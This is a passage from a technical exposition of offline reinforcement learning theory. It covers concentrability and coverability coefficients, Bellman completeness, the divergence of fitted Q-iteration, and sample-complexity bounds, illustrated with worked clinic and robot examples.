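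The choice of μ still matters. Sampling uniformly from the ten billion images can be much worse. If a room produces a particular image a thousandth of the time, a policy can reach that image and take a given action there with probability 0.001. The uniform distribution gives this pair a probability of 1 in 40 billion, so the ratio is 40 million.

Chen and Jiang prove the general version, in which C is at most the number of hidden situations times the number of actions. They also show that some suitable μ is a mixture of distributions that policies produce, except that the last action is chosen uniformly. The robot could therefore collect a log with this distribution without a simulator that places it in arbitrary rooms.

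The proof uses only the rank of the matrix of transition probabilities, so it applies more widely. This matrix has one row for each pair (s,a) and one column for each next state. If it has rank d, as in linear MDPs with d features, then every admissible distribution over states after the first transition is a weighted average of its rows, so it lies in a space of dimension d.

Among these distributions, choose d whose span has the largest volume, ν_1 to ν_d. Any other admissible distribution is a combination ν = α_1ν_1 + … + α_dν_d. Replacing ν_j by ν would multiply the volume by |α_j|. Since the volume is already the largest possible, |α_j| ≤ 1 for every j, and hence

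ν(s) ≤ ν_1(s) + … + ν_d(s) = d · (average of the ν_j at s)

Let μ be the distribution obtained by drawing the state from this average and the action uniformly. Then C ≤ d|A|. If the starting distribution lies outside the space, it must be added to the mixture, and the bound becomes (d+1)|A|. Neither bound depends on the number of states.

The argument proves that such a mixture exists but doesn't show how to find the policies that produce it. *Reinforcement Learning in Low-Rank MDPs with Density Features* (2023) describes how a learner that can interact with the environment finds them one step at a time. From a well-covered step, the learner takes a uniformly random action, which covers the next step with a coefficient larger by a factor of |A|. These data suffice to estimate the state distributions that different policies produce at that next step. The learner then selects d of these distributions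 that span the rest, which brings the coefficient for states back to d before it moves on.

### Environments that no data can cover

For some environments every data distribution is bad. Take a complete tree in which each of |A| actions leads deterministically to a different child, down to depth H. For every leaf there is a policy that reaches it with probability 1. Concentrability therefore requires μ to give each leaf a probability of at least 1/C. There are |A|^H leaves and their probabilities sum to at most 1, so

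C ≥ |A|^H

for any μ whatsoever. With two actions and depth 20, C is at least 1,048,576.

The ratio is large in the tree because no two action sequences lead to the same state, not because transitions are deterministic. Suppose transitions are still deterministic, but the state records only the step and how many times the policy has chosen the first of two actions. The 2^20 action sequences of length 20 then end in only 21 states. With two actions there are 42 state-action pairs at that step, and data spread evenly over them have a ratio of at most 42. State-based methods improve on importance sampling because paths share states, so they lose this advantage in the tree. The tree's transition matrix also has a very high rank, since every pair leads to a different next state.

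Chen and Jiang use the tree to prove that a learner needs some bound of this kind. They let the learner choose μ, because leaving an important action out of the log would show only that one can choose bad data. Each leaf gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2 and 0 otherwise, except for one leaf where the probability of a reward of 1 is 1/2 + ε. The tree's depth is 1/(1−γ), rounded down, so discounting reduces the rewards at the leaves by only a constant factor.

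The possible positions of the better leaf give |A|^H environments. F consists of their optimal Q-functions, so it is realizable and log|F| is only H·log|A|. The learner also receives a second class that contains Tf for every f in F and every one of the environments, and whose logarithm is at most 2H·log|A|. Neither class gives away which leaf is better. Finding it is like finding the best of |A|^H slot machines, which requires on the order of

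|A|^H · log(1/δ) / ε²

samples. With two actions, depth 20 and ε = 0.1, this is on the order of 10^8, while log|F| is about 14.

The lower bound also applies to learners that interact with the environment. All the environments have the same known deterministic transitions, so an interactive learner can visit any state-action pair and could reproduce any data distribution μ. The bound must therefore apply to every combination of a data distribution and an offline algorithm.

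This is consistent with upper bounds that contain C, because C is exponential in the horizon on the tree. But it rules out any guarantee that holds in all environments and is polynomial in only the horizon, |A|, log|F| and 1/ε, so the bound must also include some quantity that is large on the tree. The theorem doesn't show that this quantity must be C, and weaker coverage conditions are possible when the log covers a good policy.

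### Coverability: the best coefficient any data could attain

The examples suggest separating the part of C that comes from the environment from the part that comes from the log. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, define the coverability coefficient C_cov as the smallest concentrability coefficient that any data distribution could attain, including one designed with full knowledge of the environment. They work with episodes of H steps and allow a separate distribution μ_h for each step h. Let d_h^π be the distribution over state-action pairs that π produces at step h. Then

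C_cov = min_{μ_1,…,μ_H} max_{π,h,s,a} d_h^π(s,a) / μ_h(s,a)

The minimum over all data distributions looks hard to compute, but it has a simple form. Let m_h(s,a) be the largest probability with which any policy reaches the pair (s,a) at step h. Then

C_cov = max_h Σ_{s,a} m_h(s,a)

If some μ_h has coefficient C, then m_h(s,a) ≤ C·μ_h(s,a) for every pair, and summing over pairs gives Σ m_h(s,a) ≤ C. C_cov therefore cannot be smaller than this sum, which we call M_h. The probability distribution μ_h(s,a) = m_h(s,a)/M_h attains the bound, because d_h^π(s,a) ≤ m_h(s,a) for every policy π, so the ratio d_h^π(s,a)/μ_h(s,a) is at most M_h. The best data distribution thus samples each pair in proportion to the highest probability with which any policy reaches it.

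In the clinic, a policy can keep the patient ill until step h with probability 1 by waiting, so both ill pairs have a maximal probability of 1. Both well pairs have a maximal probability of 1 − (2/3)^h. The sum over the four pairs is therefore 4 − 2·(2/3)^h, which is 2 at h = 0, when every patient is ill, and approaches 4 as h grows. In a contextual bandit, m(s,a) = d_0(s) for every action, so the sum is |A|. In the tree, every leaf contributes at least 1, so the sum is again at least |A|^H.

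Coverability is small when different policies mostly visit the same pairs, and large when each policy can visit pairs that the others don't. Li shows that, for any μ, the concentrability coefficient is at least C_cov and at most the pushforward coefficient, which can be arbitrarily larger.

Irrelevant detail in the state does not raise C_cov. Xie and colleagues prove this for images of hidden situations and for noise that evolves independently of the actions. Suppose the clinic's state also includes the weather, which a policy may react to. For any fixed history of the weather, such a policy is equivalent to some policy for the original clinic, so it reaches a given condition and action with probability at most m_h(s,a). The probability of reaching them together with a particular kind of weather is therefore at most m_h(s,a) times the probability of that weather. Summing this bound over all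 conditions, actions and kinds of weather gives the original sum.

A small C_cov guarantees that a good data distribution exists, but the logged data may be far from it. With 21 states and 2 actions, C_cov is at most 42, even in the worst case of Xiao and colleagues, where a logging policy fixed in advance needs exponentially many episodes.

A learner that can adapt does much better. Xie and colleagues analyzed GOLF, an existing online algorithm that keeps every function still compatible with the data and then follows the most optimistic one. If F is finite and Tf stays in F for every f, and the total reward of an episode is at most 1, its summed loss over T episodes is at most of order

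H √( C_cov · T · log|F| )

up to logarithmic factors. GOLF does not know the best μ and makes no attempt to find it. The proof counts a pair as explored once the probabilities with which past policies reached it at step h add up to C_cov·μ_h(s,a), where μ_h is the best data distribution. Before that point, the pair can absorb a total probability of at most 2C_cov·μ_h(s,a). Summed over all pairs, this is 2C_cov. At each step of the episode, then, the learner should expect to meet an unexplored pair at most 2C_cov times, no matter how many episodes it runs.

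*Scalable Online Exploration via Coverability* (2024) uses the coefficient as an objective for data collection. Given a distribution μ with coefficient C, the learner optimises a mixture of policies so that the mixture's data cover every other policy in an average sense, with a coefficient of at most 2C. This turns a distribution that someone can only sample from or write down into a set of policies that an agent can run to collect data.

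## Bellman completeness: the further condition that fitted value methods need

The log of a multi-step problem has no labels for Q*, so the usual remedy is to construct labels from the learner's previous estimate.

### Fitted Q-iteration

Fitted Q-iteration starts from any function f_0 in F. In round k, the learner gives each logged tuple (s,a,r,s') the label

y = r + γ max_a' f_{k−1}(s',a')

and takes as f_k the member of F with the smallest average of (f(s,a) − y)². After many rounds, it outputs the greedy policy of the last fit. To evaluate a fixed policy π, it uses f_{k−1}(s',π) in place of the maximum, and the method then goes by the name fitted Q-evaluation. Chen and Jiang point out that the deep Q-network (DQN), a well-known method with a neural network as F, is close to an incremental version of the same procedure.

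The label has mean (Tf_{k−1})(s,a), so with unlimited data, round k returns the member of F closest to Tf_{k−1} under μ. Realizability guarantees that Tf_{k−1} is in F when f_{k−1} = Q*, but by then the learner has already found Q*.

### Two states are enough for divergence

*Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming* (Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, 1996) gives the standard example of what can go wrong. It has two states and one action. The first state leads to the second, the second leads back to itself, and every reward is zero, so Q* = 0. For every real number w, F contains the function with value w in the first state and 2w in the second, so Q* is in F, at w = 0. The log contains both states equally often, so C is at most 2.

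Let w be the current fit. Both states lead to the second one, so every label is 2γw. The next fit w' minimises

(w' − 2γw)² + (2w' − 2γw)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives 5w' = 6γw, or w' = (6γ/5)·w. For γ above 5/6, the factor exceeds 1, and the estimates grow without limit unless w starts at 0. With γ = 0.9, the factor is 1.08, and a hundred rounds multiply w by about 2,200. More data would not help, because the calculation contains no sampling error. Limiting w would not help either, because the fit would reach the limit and stay there.

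The harm comes from the projection onto F. Tf is 2γw in both states, but the only constant function in F is zero. The least-squares fit is 1.2γw in the first state and 2.4γw in the second. It overshoots in the second state, and that state's value determines all the labels in the next round.

Jiang and Xie trace this to a mismatch between two measures of distance. T shrinks the largest difference between two functions by the factor γ. Projection onto a linear class never increases their root-mean-square difference under μ, but it can increase the largest one, here by a factor of 1.2. If the log follows a distribution that the evaluated policy leaves unchanged from one step to the next, T^π also shrinks the root-mean-square difference, so both properties hold for the same measure of distance. In the example, such a log would contain only the second state, and the update would be w' = γw. *Fitted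 Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (2025) reweights the regression towards such a distribution, which requires the density ratio between that distribution and the log's.

The divergence here is specific to one algorithm. A learner that kept a separate value for each state would succeed, and so would one that solved w = (6γ/5)·w directly, which gives w = 0 unless γ = 5/6. Chen and Jiang prove that realizability is enough whenever the number of states is small and the log covers all state-action pairs evenly, even for a learner that has access to each state only through the values F assigns to it. So no example with two states can rule out every algorithm, though Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues later ruled out every algorithm using examples with very large state spaces.

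### Double sampling and the helper class

The learner could search F for the function with the smallest mean squared Bellman error instead of iterating. This works in the two-state example because the Bellman error is (1 − 2γ)w in the first state and 2(1 − γ)w in the second, and only w = 0 makes both zero.

In general, the log does not reveal this error, because of the variance term that made the learner in the clinic prefer the constant function 5 to Q*. Write L(g;f) for the mean squared difference under μ between g(s,a) and the label r + γ max_a' f(s',a'). Then

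L(g;f) = E_μ[ (g − Tf)² ] + γ² E_μ[ Var( max_a' f(s',a') ) ]

where the variance is over the next state s' given (s,a). With g = f, the first term is the one to minimise, and the second is the unwanted variance. Ordinary regression has a noise term as well, but it is the same for every candidate and can't change their ranking. Here the labels depend on f, and so does their noise.

The simulator remedy of drawing two next states, called double sampling, goes back to Baird, who identified the problem in 1995. If y_1 and y_2 are the two labels, the product (f − y_1)(f − y_2) has mean (f − Tf)², because the two noise terms are independent. *Statistical Complexity of Soft Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025) ranks double sampling as the strongest of the requirements it compares. In *Borrowing From the Future*, Zhu and Ying (2019) replace the second draw with randomness from later in the trajectory.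 Their training stays close to the unbiased version when transition probabilities change slowly from state to state.

Antos, Szepesvári and Munos found a remedy that needs only single next states. The variance term does not depend on g, so a second regression can estimate it. The learner takes a helper class G and chooses the f in F that minimises

L(f;f) − min_{g∈G} L(g;f) = E_μ[ (f − Tf)² ] − min_{g∈G} E_μ[ (g − Tf)² ]

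The variance terms have cancelled. If G contains Tf, the last term is zero and the criterion equals the mean squared Bellman error. Otherwise, the criterion understates that error by the squared distance from Tf to G.

Suppose the clinic's log contains all four pairs equally often and F again contains Q* and the constant 5. T maps the constant to the function with value 4.5 for an ill patient and 5.5 for a well one. Let G contain this function and Q*. For Q*, both parts of the criterion are 0.28, so its score is 0. For the constant, the first part is 0.25 and the second is 0, because the helper fits the labels perfectly, so its score is 0.25. The learner therefore picks Q*. But if G is the same as F, the best helper for the constant is the constant itself. Both candidates then score 0, and the learner can't tell them apart even with unlimited data.

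Chen and Jiang show that when G = F, any limit of fitted Q-iteration also minimises this criterion, but the iteration has no fixed point and oscillates if the criterion's minimum on the logged data is above zero.

The criterion is harder to optimise, because each candidate f requires a search over g. Lee and Yang (2026) write in *Bellman Residual Minimization for Control* that minimising the Bellman error converges more stably than dynamic programming when the learner approximates value functions, but is often less efficient in practice. Jiang and Xie report some successes with neural networks but also difficulties with tuning, whereas practitioners have refined the iterative methods for years.

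### Completeness and its shortfall

Both methods need the same condition. A class F is Bellman complete if Tf ∈ F for every f in F. With a separate helper class G, this becomes Tf ∈ G for every f in F. The condition covers every f because the fits depend on the random log, so we can't know in advance which functions the iteration will produce.

When F serves as its own helper class, the shortfall has a name, the inherent Bellman error:

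max_{f∈F} min_{g∈F} E_μ[ (g − Tf)² ]

(Some authors omit the square or use the maximum norm.) With unlimited data, the inherent Bellman error is the largest mean squared error that one round of fitted Q-iteration can add. In the two-state example, let γ = 0.9 and restrict w to between −1/2 and 1/2. The worst case is w = 1/2, where Tf is 0.9 in both states and the closest member of F has values 0.5 and 1. The inherent Bellman error is therefore (0.16 + 0.01)/2 = 0.085.

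A finite complete class is always realizable. Applying T to any member of the class gives another member, which is closer to Q* unless the first already equals Q*. Because the class is finite, repeated applications must eventually reach Q*. This argument fails when completeness uses a separate helper class, and realizability of F is then an additional assumption.

In the clinic, adding one function can break completeness. The class containing only Q* is complete, because TQ* = Q*. If we add the constant 5, the class is no longer complete, because T maps 5 to a function with value 4.5 for an ill patient and 5.5 for a well one, which is not in the class. Adding that function does not restore completeness, because T maps it to another missing function, with value 4.35 for treating an ill patient, 4.05 for waiting and 5.95 for a well patient. After k applications of T to the constant 5, the value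 of a well patient is 10 − 5·0.9^k. This value rises with every application without reaching 10, so each application gives a new function, and no finite class that contains the constant 5 is complete in the clinic. The class of all functions is complete, but in a large state space it is far too big to learn from.

Enlarging G only increases the amount of data needed, but enlarging F can break completeness. Even one extra function that breaks it can leave a constant performance gap. In *On the Role of General Function Approximation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) contrast this with supervised learning, where the harm from an overly rich class shrinks as the data grow.

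### Where completeness holds

In a linear MDP, transitions have the form φ(s,a)·ψ(s') and rewards the form φ(s,a)·θ_R, so

(Tf)(s,a) = φ(s,a) · ( θ_R + γ Σ_s' ψ(s') max_a' f(s',a') )

The vector in parentheses does not depend on s or a, so Tf is linear in φ and the class of linear functions of φ is complete. If the learner knows only a family of candidate feature maps that includes φ, the union of their linear classes is also complete.

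The formula implies more than completeness, because it holds for every f, linear or not. Jiang and Xie show that a linear class has this stronger property only if the process is a linear MDP. Completeness alone does not require this. For example, if all rewards are zero and F consists of the functions that depend only on the action, then Tf is the constant γ max_a f(a), which is in F whatever the transition probabilities are.

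*Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (2025) notes that the linear class can be incomplete even when every Q^π is linear in known features. It proves that a minor modification of the process restores completeness, but the learner doesn't know the modification in advance.

Completeness can also come from grouping states. A bisimulation is a grouping in which any two states of the same group have, for each action, the same reward and the same probability of moving to each group. For the robot whose camera shows one of a billion images per room, grouping images by room is a bisimulation, provided rewards depend only on the room and the action. Chen and Jiang prove that the class of functions that are constant on groups is complete exactly when the grouping is a bisimulation. If the grouping is a bisimulation, completeness follows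 immediately. Conversely, suppose the class is complete. Applying T to f = 0 gives the reward function, so rewards must be constant on groups. Applying T to the function that is 1 on one group and 0 elsewhere gives the reward plus γ times the probability of moving to that group, so these probabilities must be constant on groups too.

Grouping states with the same Q* gives a realizable function class, but the class may not be Bellman complete. For example, let γ = 0.9, and suppose one state gives a reward of 0.9 and ends the episode, while another gives no reward and leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The first two states both have value 0.9, so they are grouped together. But T maps the zero function to 0.9 in the first state and 0 in the second, and no function in the class can assign them different values.

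Morimura (2026), in *Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation*, gives a similar criterion for the class of functions of a single numerical summary of the state. Under a fixed policy, this class has zero inherent Bellman error exactly when the distribution of the next summary depends on the current state only through the current summary.

A realizable class of models provides completeness without assuming any structure in the dynamics. Let F contain the optimal Q-function of every model, and let G contain the result of applying every model's Bellman operator to every member of F. One of the models is the true one, so G contains Tf for every f in F. With m models, G has at most m² members, so log|G| is at most 2 log m. For the clinic with three candidate cure probabilities, G has at most nine functions.

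To make a single class approximately complete, Jiang and Xie add all these images to F and repeat the step about 1/(1−γ) times. Each round multiplies the size of the class by at most m + 1, so log|F| grows roughly in proportion to the horizon.

### Deterministic transitions

If each state-action pair has only one possible next state, the variance term is zero for every f, so the learner can measure Bellman errors directly from the log and needs neither completeness nor a helper class. Random rewards don't change this, because their noise is the same for all candidates.

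When rewards are deterministic too, the proof takes a few lines. Q* has zero Bellman error on every logged tuple, so the learner can choose a function f̂ in F with the same property. Consider any f whose mean squared Bellman error under μ is m. No squared error exceeds B² = 1/(1−γ)², so a random tuple exposes a nonzero error with probability at least m/B². All n tuples miss it with probability at most (1 − m/B²)^n ≤ exp(−nm/B²). Summing over the members of F gives, with probability at least 1−δ,

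E_μ[ (f̂ − Tf̂)² ] ≤ log(|F|/δ) / ( (1−γ)² n )

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) uses the same fact for a learner that collects its own data and sees only each episode's total reward. For logged data, *Distributional Off-policy Evaluation with Bellman Residual Minimization* (2024) estimates the whole distribution of a policy's return. The estimate's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n when rewards and transitions are deterministic and the class is realizable.

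The exception applies to minimising the Bellman error but not to fitted Q-iteration, which diverges in the two-state example even though the transitions there are deterministic.

With unlimited data, the function that minimises L(f;f) has a mean squared Bellman error of at most γ² times the average variance of the next state's optimal value, because L(Q*;Q*) equals that amount. A little randomness in the transitions therefore causes only a little error. In the clinic the bound is 0.28, which does not rule out the constant function, whose error is 0.25.

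### Is it a reasonable assumption?

Jiang and Xie call the nature of completeness a topic of debate. Mao and colleagues argue against completeness because it amounts to a separate realizability assumption for each function in F. If, without prior knowledge, a class needs e^N members to be sure of containing one target, it might need e^(e^N) members to contain a target for each of those e^N functions. The sample size grows with the logarithm of the class size, so it would then be exponential in N.

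This need not happen, since the logarithm only doubles in the construction from a model class. But that construction uses knowledge of the candidate dynamics. The objection still applies to someone who lacks that knowledge and picks a neural network for its flexibility. Mao and colleagues also concede that most algorithms need some assumption of this type, because the algorithms must approximate a target for every candidate policy.

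Golowich and Moitra (2024), in *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, defend the condition for linear classes, calling a low inherent Bellman error "essentially the minimal assumption required for value iteration to succeed". This is persuasive for value iteration, but it leaves open whether a different method could succeed under a weaker condition. The loss of their algorithm grows with the square root of the inherent Bellman error (which is not itself a squared error), and their lower bound shows that this is unavoidable. Up to constants and other factors, an inherent Bellman error of 0.01 can thus cause a loss of 0.1, whereas in many other settings the loss is only proportional to the violation.

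Completeness also doesn't make up for poor coverage. Liu and colleagues constructed problems where a class of four functions is complete and the log covers the optimal policy well, but the required number of samples can grow with the square root of the number of states.

Some recent methods for policy evaluation require neither completeness nor realizability, but give a weaker guarantee. Van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, adjust a given value predictor until, among states with the same prediction, the average Bellman target matches that prediction. A calibrated predictor can still be wrong about individual states. If half of the logged patients in the clinic are ill, the constant 5 is calibrated, because the average target is 0.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 5, but the true values under constant treatment are 7.5 and 10. Morimura uses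 a small sample collected under the evaluated policy to predict where the given predictor is wrong, and groups states by predicted error rather than by predicted value. This reduced the predictor's error every time in a synthetic process, a customer-management simulator and three continuous-control tasks, including in cases where the original calibration had increased it.

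## How the conditions give a sample bound without the number of states

Completeness, realizability and concentrability together are enough to bound the loss of the learned policy. The simplest proof uses the helper-class method with F as its own helper class. Theorists call it the minimax method, because the learner minimises over f and, by subtracting the best helper's error, maximises over g. On a log of n tuples, it gives each f in F the score

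Ê(f) = L_D(f;f) − min_{g∈F} L_D(g;f)

where L_D is the average over the log that replaces the expectation in L. The learner picks the function f̂ with the lowest score and outputs its greedy policy π_f̂. Assume that F is realizable and complete, that μ has concentrability coefficient C, and that all functions in F take values between 0 and V_max = 1/(1−γ), the largest possible return.

### A small Bellman error under μ

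Write y_f for the label r + γ max_a' f(s',a') that f produces. For a pair of functions g and f, let X be the squared error of g on this label minus that of Tf:

X = (g(s,a) − y_f)² − ((Tf)(s,a) − y_f)²

As in the regression bound, X has mean m = E_μ[(g − Tf)²] and variance at most 4V_max²·m. Let ℓ = log(2|F|/δ). By Bernstein's inequality, with probability at least 1−δ, the average of X over the log is at most

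V_max·√(8mℓ/n) + 4V_max²·ℓ/(3n)

below m. This holds at once for the 2|F| pairs that the proof needs, which are those with g = f and those with f = Q*.

Realizability means that Q* is in F, so the winner's score is no higher than that of Q*. The score of Q* can exceed zero only if some helper g fits the labels of Q* better than Q* does. By the inequality above, such a helper's advantage is at most −m + V_max·√(8mℓ/n) + 4V_max²·ℓ/(3n), which does not exceed 10V_max²·ℓ/(3n) for any m.

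Completeness enters through Tf̂. Because Tf̂ is one of the available helpers, the score of f̂ is at least L_D(f̂;f̂) − L_D(Tf̂;f̂), which is the average of X for g = f = f̂. This average is therefore also at most 10V_max²·ℓ/(3n), and the mean squared Bellman error m of f̂ satisfies

m ≤ V_max·√(8mℓ/n) + 14V_max²·ℓ/(3n)

Solving for m gives

E_μ[ (f̂ − Tf̂)² ] ≤ 16 · V_max² · log(2|F|/δ) / n

Jiang and Xie state this result up to a constant factor, as V_max²·log(|F|/δ)/n. The error bound for regression with labels between 0 and V_max has the same order, so having no labels for Q* increases the bound by only a constant factor. With V_max = 10, a million functions in F, δ = 0.05 and ten million tuples, the bound is 0.0028, or a root-mean-square error of 0.053.

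### From the Bellman error to the return

The next step relates Bellman errors to returns. Run a policy π and write the value of f at the first state-action pair as

f(s_0,a_0) = Σ_t γ^t [ f(s_t,a_t) − γ f(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}) ]

where everything except the first term cancels. Subtracting the discounted rewards from both sides and taking expectations turns each bracket into the policy-specific Bellman error f − T^π f at step t. Weighted by γ^t, the steps add up to the occupancy divided by 1−γ, so

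E[ f(s_0,π) ] − J(π) = E_{d^π}[ f − T^π f ] / (1−γ)

The left-hand side is the error of f as an estimate of the policy's return. For example, let f be the constant 5 in the clinic and let π always treat. The Bellman error is 0.5 for an ill patient (occupancy 0.25) and −0.5 for a well patient (occupancy 0.75). The weighted average is −0.25, and dividing it by 0.1 gives −2.5, which equals the estimated return of 5 minus the true return of 7.5.

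Applying the identity to both π* and π_f bounds the difference between their returns. The greedy policy maximises f, so f(s_0,π*) ≤ f(s_0,π_f), and hence

J(π*) − J(π_f) ≤ ( J(π*) − E[f(s_0,π*)] ) + ( E[f(s_0,π_f)] − J(π_f) )

The identity turns each parenthesis into an average Bellman error. T^π f never exceeds Tf, and the two are equal for the greedy policy of f, which gives

J(π*) − J(π_f) ≤ ( E_{d^π*}[ Tf − f ] + E_{d^π_f}[ f − Tf ] ) / (1−γ)

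This is a form of the performance-difference lemma. Xie and Jiang (2020), in *Q∗ Approximation Schemes for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, prove it for every function f and any comparison policy, not only π*. The learned policy loses reward if f is lower than Tf where the optimal policy goes, or higher than Tf where the learned policy goes.

In the clinic, the constant 5 gives both actions the same value. Suppose its greedy policy breaks the tie by waiting, so the patient stays ill and the return is 0. The first average in the lemma is 0.25 and the second is 0.5, so the bound is (0.25 + 0.5)/0.1 = 7.5, which equals the loss.

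### The bound and its numbers

Concentrability enters last. The occupancies of π* and π_f̂ are both at most Cμ. An average error is at most the root-mean-square error, and moving the latter to μ costs a factor of √C by the change-of-measure lemma. Hence

J(π*) − J(π_f̂) ≤ 2√C/(1−γ) · √( E_μ[ (f̂ − Tf̂)² ] )

≤ 8 · V_max/(1−γ) · √( C · log(2|F|/δ) / n )

with probability at least 1−δ. In the usual notation, the loss is of order V_max/(1−γ)·√(C·log(|F|/δ)/n). To get a loss of at most ε, it is enough to have on the order of

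C · V_max² · log(|F|/δ) / ( (1−γ)² · ε² )

samples. The robot that moves among ten rooms with four actions has C = 40 for suitable data. With γ = 0.9, V_max = 10, a million functions, δ = 0.05 and ε = 1, which is a tenth of the largest possible return, the expression is about 6.7 million. The table shows how it changes when one quantity changes.

| Change | Samples, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
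| none | 6.7 million |
| 10^12 functions instead of 10^6 | 12 million |
| C = 400 instead of 40 | 67 million |
| ε = 0.1 instead of 1 | 670 million |
| γ = 0.99, with ε still a tenth of V_max | 670 million |

The proof above gives a constant factor of 64 and has log(2|F|/δ) in place of log(|F|/δ), which together raise the first entry to about 450 million. Theorists usually compare only the orders of growth of such bounds, because the constants come from loose inequalities.

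Some of the inequalities can be very loose. With the uniform log in the clinic, where C = 4, the constant 5 has a root-mean-square Bellman error of 0.5. The bound on its loss is 2 × 2 × 0.5/0.1 = 20, which exceeds the largest possible return. The performance-difference lemma gave 7.5, and the difference comes from ignoring the signs of the errors and using the worst ratio C for both policies.

### Where the number of states would have entered

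The proof uses a single average error under μ rather than a sum of errors over states, so |S| could enter the bound only through log|F| or C.

The number of states would enter the bound through log|F| if the class F placed no restriction on the values of different states. Suppose the robot's learner stores one of 100 possible values for each of its 40 billion state-action pairs. Then log|F| is 40 billion × log 100, or about 1.8 × 10^11, and the number of samples rises from 6.7 million to about 7 × 10^16. With a poor choice of μ, such as uniform sampling of the robot's images, the number of states would enter through C instead.

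The analysis of small problems shows the dependence directly. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a learner that estimates the transition probabilities separately for each state-action pair. If N is the size of the log and C* bounds the coverage ratio of an optimal policy, the estimate at state s has an error of order √(C*/(N·d*(s))), leaving out variances and logarithms, where d*(s) is that policy's occupancy of s. Weighting each error by d*(s) and summing gives

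√(C*/N) · Σ_s √(d*(s))

The sum can be as large as √|S|, so solving for N puts |S| in the sample size. The full bound for the separate estimates is |S|·C*/((1−γ)³ε²), up to logarithms, which for the robot is about 10^13 × C*. But this bound grows more slowly with the horizon, as 1/(1−γ)³ rather than the 1/(1−γ)⁴ in the bound for function classes when V_max is written as 1/(1−γ). By these bounds, separate estimates are therefore the better choice in a problem with a hundred states.

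Without completeness, the error can depend on the number of states even for a tiny class. Duan, Jin and Li (2021), in *Risk Bounds and Rademacher Complexity in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, prove that for every algorithm and every S there is a process with S states, a single action and a class of two functions in which the algorithm's mean squared Bellman error exceeds the better function's by at least order min(1, √S/n). If states are black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, √S is about 10^118. The result concerns minimising the Bellman error, and a learner could in principle find a good policy without doing so. It also requires that the data contain only one next state per state-action pair. They also show that with double sampling, which gives two independent next states per pair, the excess error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for typical classes, even if F is neither complete nor realizable.

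### Why the log must cover every policy

Evaluating a fixed policy π requires much less coverage, because the data need not include state-action pairs that π never visits. By the first identity, the error of the estimated return depends only on Bellman errors under d^π. If d^π ≤ C_π·μ and F is realizable and complete for T^π, then the error is of order V_max/(1−γ)·√(C_π·log(|F|/δ)/n).

The bound for learning contains two occupancies, those of π* and π_f̂. Coverage of π* is a natural requirement, since the learner can hardly imitate good behaviour that never appears in the data. Because π_f̂ is not known in advance, the standard approach, as Jiang and Xie explain, is to assume coverage for every policy the method might output, meaning the greedy policy of every f in F.

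Without this requirement, a learner can fail even with a large log. Chen and colleagues give an example with one state and two actions, whose mean rewards are 1 and 0 with normally distributed noise of variance 1. The log contains the better action N − 1 times and the worse action once. However large N is, the single reward for the worse action exceeds the average for the better one with a probability of at least 0.075, so a learner that picks the action with the higher average has an expected loss of at least that much. The log covers the best policy almost perfectly, with a ratio of N/(N−1), but the ratio for the worse action is N. The term √(C/n) in the bound is therefore √(N/N) = 1, which does not shrink as the log grows either.

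The learner selects the candidate that looks best, and estimation error can make a poorly covered candidate look best. Pessimism penalises uncertain estimates, so the data need not cover the learned policy.

### The version for fitted Q-iteration

The proof for fitted Q-iteration follows the same plan, but errors build up over the rounds. Completeness makes the regression in each round well-specified, but the target Tf_{k−1} depends on the same log, so the regression bound must hold for all |F| possible targets at once. This replaces log|F| with 2·log|F|, and the resulting bound covers every round without growing with the number of rounds. Chen and Jiang handle data reuse this way, whereas some other analyses assume a fresh log for each round.

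Write ‖g‖_ν for the root-mean-square size of g under ν, and let e bound ‖f_k − Tf_{k−1}‖_μ in every round. For every admissible ν,

‖f_k − Q*‖_ν ≤ √C · e + γ · ‖f_{k−1} − Q*‖_ν'

The first term is the new regression error, moved from μ to ν. The second is the old error, which T shrinks by the factor γ. The distribution ν' belongs to the next time step. It results from drawing a pair from ν, moving to the next state, and taking the action at which the larger of f_{k−1} and Q* is highest. Since ν' is again admissible, the inequality applies to it too. Unrolling K rounds gives

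‖f_K − Q*‖_ν ≤ √C · e/(1−γ) + γ^K · V_max

Acting greedily on f_K multiplies this error by at most 2/(1−γ), so

J(π*) − J(π_{f_K}) ≤ 2√C · e/(1−γ)² + 2γ^K · V_max/(1−γ)

The last term is the remaining influence of the arbitrary starting function f_0. For γ = 0.9 it is 200 × 0.9^K, which falls below 0.1 after 73 rounds. Further rounds hardly improve the guarantee, and only more data can reduce e.

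Jiang and Xie also interpret γ^K for a fixed policy. If f_0 = 0, then K rounds estimate the return of a process that stops after K steps, and the later rewards add at most γ^K·V_max. The functions f_K, …, f_1 act as one value function that depends on the number of steps left. Each applies at a different time step, so the data must cover the distribution of each step separately. The minimax method only needs the data to cover occupancies, which average over all steps.

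The difference can be large. Suppose a process with one action moves through ten states in a fixed cycle, and μ is uniform. At any step, all the probability is on one state, so its ratio to μ is 10. With γ = 0.9, the starting state has the largest occupancy, 0.1/(1 − 0.9^10), or about 0.154, so the largest ratio is 1.54. Xie and Jiang show that even with only one action, the coefficient for occupancies can be smaller by a factor of order 1/(1−γ) than any coefficient defined step by step.

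*Finite-Sample Theory for Fitted Q-Iteration When Actions Are Functions* (2026) extends this kind of analysis to actions that are themselves functions. The influence of the starting function after M rounds is (γC_B)^M, where C_B limits how much one transition can increase a function's root-mean-square size under a reference distribution. The coverage factor is now inside the power, so this term vanishes with more rounds only if γC_B < 1. With γ = 0.9, C_B must be below 1.11. The records may be dependent, as long as the dependence fades quickly with the time between them.

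### The horizon

Chen and Jiang proved in 2019 that both methods reach a loss of at most ε·V_max with a sample size of order

C · log(|F|/δ) / ( ε² · (1−γ)⁴ )

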